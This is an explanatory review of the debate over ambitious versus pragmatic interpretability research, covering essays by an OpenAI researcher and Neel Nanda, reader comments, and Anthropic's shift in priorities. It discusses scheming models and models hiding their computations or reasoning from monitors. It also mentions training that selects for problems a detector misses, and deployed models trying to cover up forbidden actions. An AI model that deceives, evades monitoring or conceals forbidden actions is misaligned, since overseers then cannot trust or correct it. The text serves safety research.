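*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that researchers should try to understand a network's mechanism. Its author compares this to using a debugger instead of guessing at a bug from scattered print statements. The mechanism could distinguish an honest model from a scheming one even if they behave the same way. The author also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

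On this view, researchers can keep working without a perfect definition of "full understanding" because they are nowhere near the limits of the metrics they already have. The essay proposes two demanding tests: replacing activations with values predicted from their explanations, and causal scrubbing, both without any loss of performance. According to the essay, every current technique scores zero on the strongest metrics anyone can devise. This assessment is harsher than the partial scores from causal scrubbing on small models, but those explanations did not preserve full performance either.

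One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped that less rigorous arguments would be enough, but self-repair and components that work against the right answer made this look difficult in practice.

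Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a similar case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. The argument is that a deceptive AI can fake its words more easily than its internal computations. Nanda now thinks that people who argue this hold interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Researchers miss some features and misread others, they have no ground truth to check against, and each model contains many odd, half-learned rules. A capable AI might also learn to make its computations hard to read.

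Proving that no objectives remain undiscovered is the hardest part. Nanda asks whether someone would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception. Interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but failing to find anything is only weak evidence that it is aligned. Nanda therefore recommends combining interpretability with other imperfect safeguards, such as reading a model's written reasoning or testing it in situations designed to elicit misbehavior. The summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin similarly suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other techniques.

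A reader of Nanda's essay suggested a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but objected that current explanations account for more like 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. Nanda disagreed with the suggestion under the current meaning of "understanding", because reconstructed activations can carry information that nobody has understood. A stricter definition might solve that problem, but Nanda would still worry about what could emerge from combining many rules that make sense individually. Running only the understood part can also currently mean running a much worse model, as Anthropic's replacement model showed.

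Another commenter thought that safety might not require a complete list of objectives, because a capable AI that is already close to aligned would either help people correct its remaining flaws or pretend to. Researchers would then need to know only whether deception was rising or falling. That would be much easier to determine, but the argument holds only if no other outcome is likely. A model might pursue a harmful objective without deceiving anyone about it.

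One reader pointed out that even a complete explanation may go out of date if the agent keeps learning after its release. Nanda expected explanations to remain accurate unless the new learning used a sizable fraction of the original training compute, and suggested updating the tools if it did. A claim of completeness would still need to specify the date and the version of the model it covers.

Anthropic's team also long aimed to decompose models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behavior, but it now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve tasks without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This makes it harder to catch problems by reading what a model writes.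 Another is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text works well enough to help monitor deployed models. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

The change follows Google DeepMind's move to more practical problems, announced a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter replied that people can rarely foresee how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially before they had developed them. Cammarata's work on neurons also offers a technical reason for optimism.

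A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay raised a more specific concern about pragmatic methods. If developers use a warning signal to decide how to train a model, they may end up selecting for models that still have the problem but no longer trigger the signal. Understanding the cause could let them fix the problem itself. The commenter still wanted both kinds of research to continue, and thought that AI might eventually do much of the work needed for a full account.
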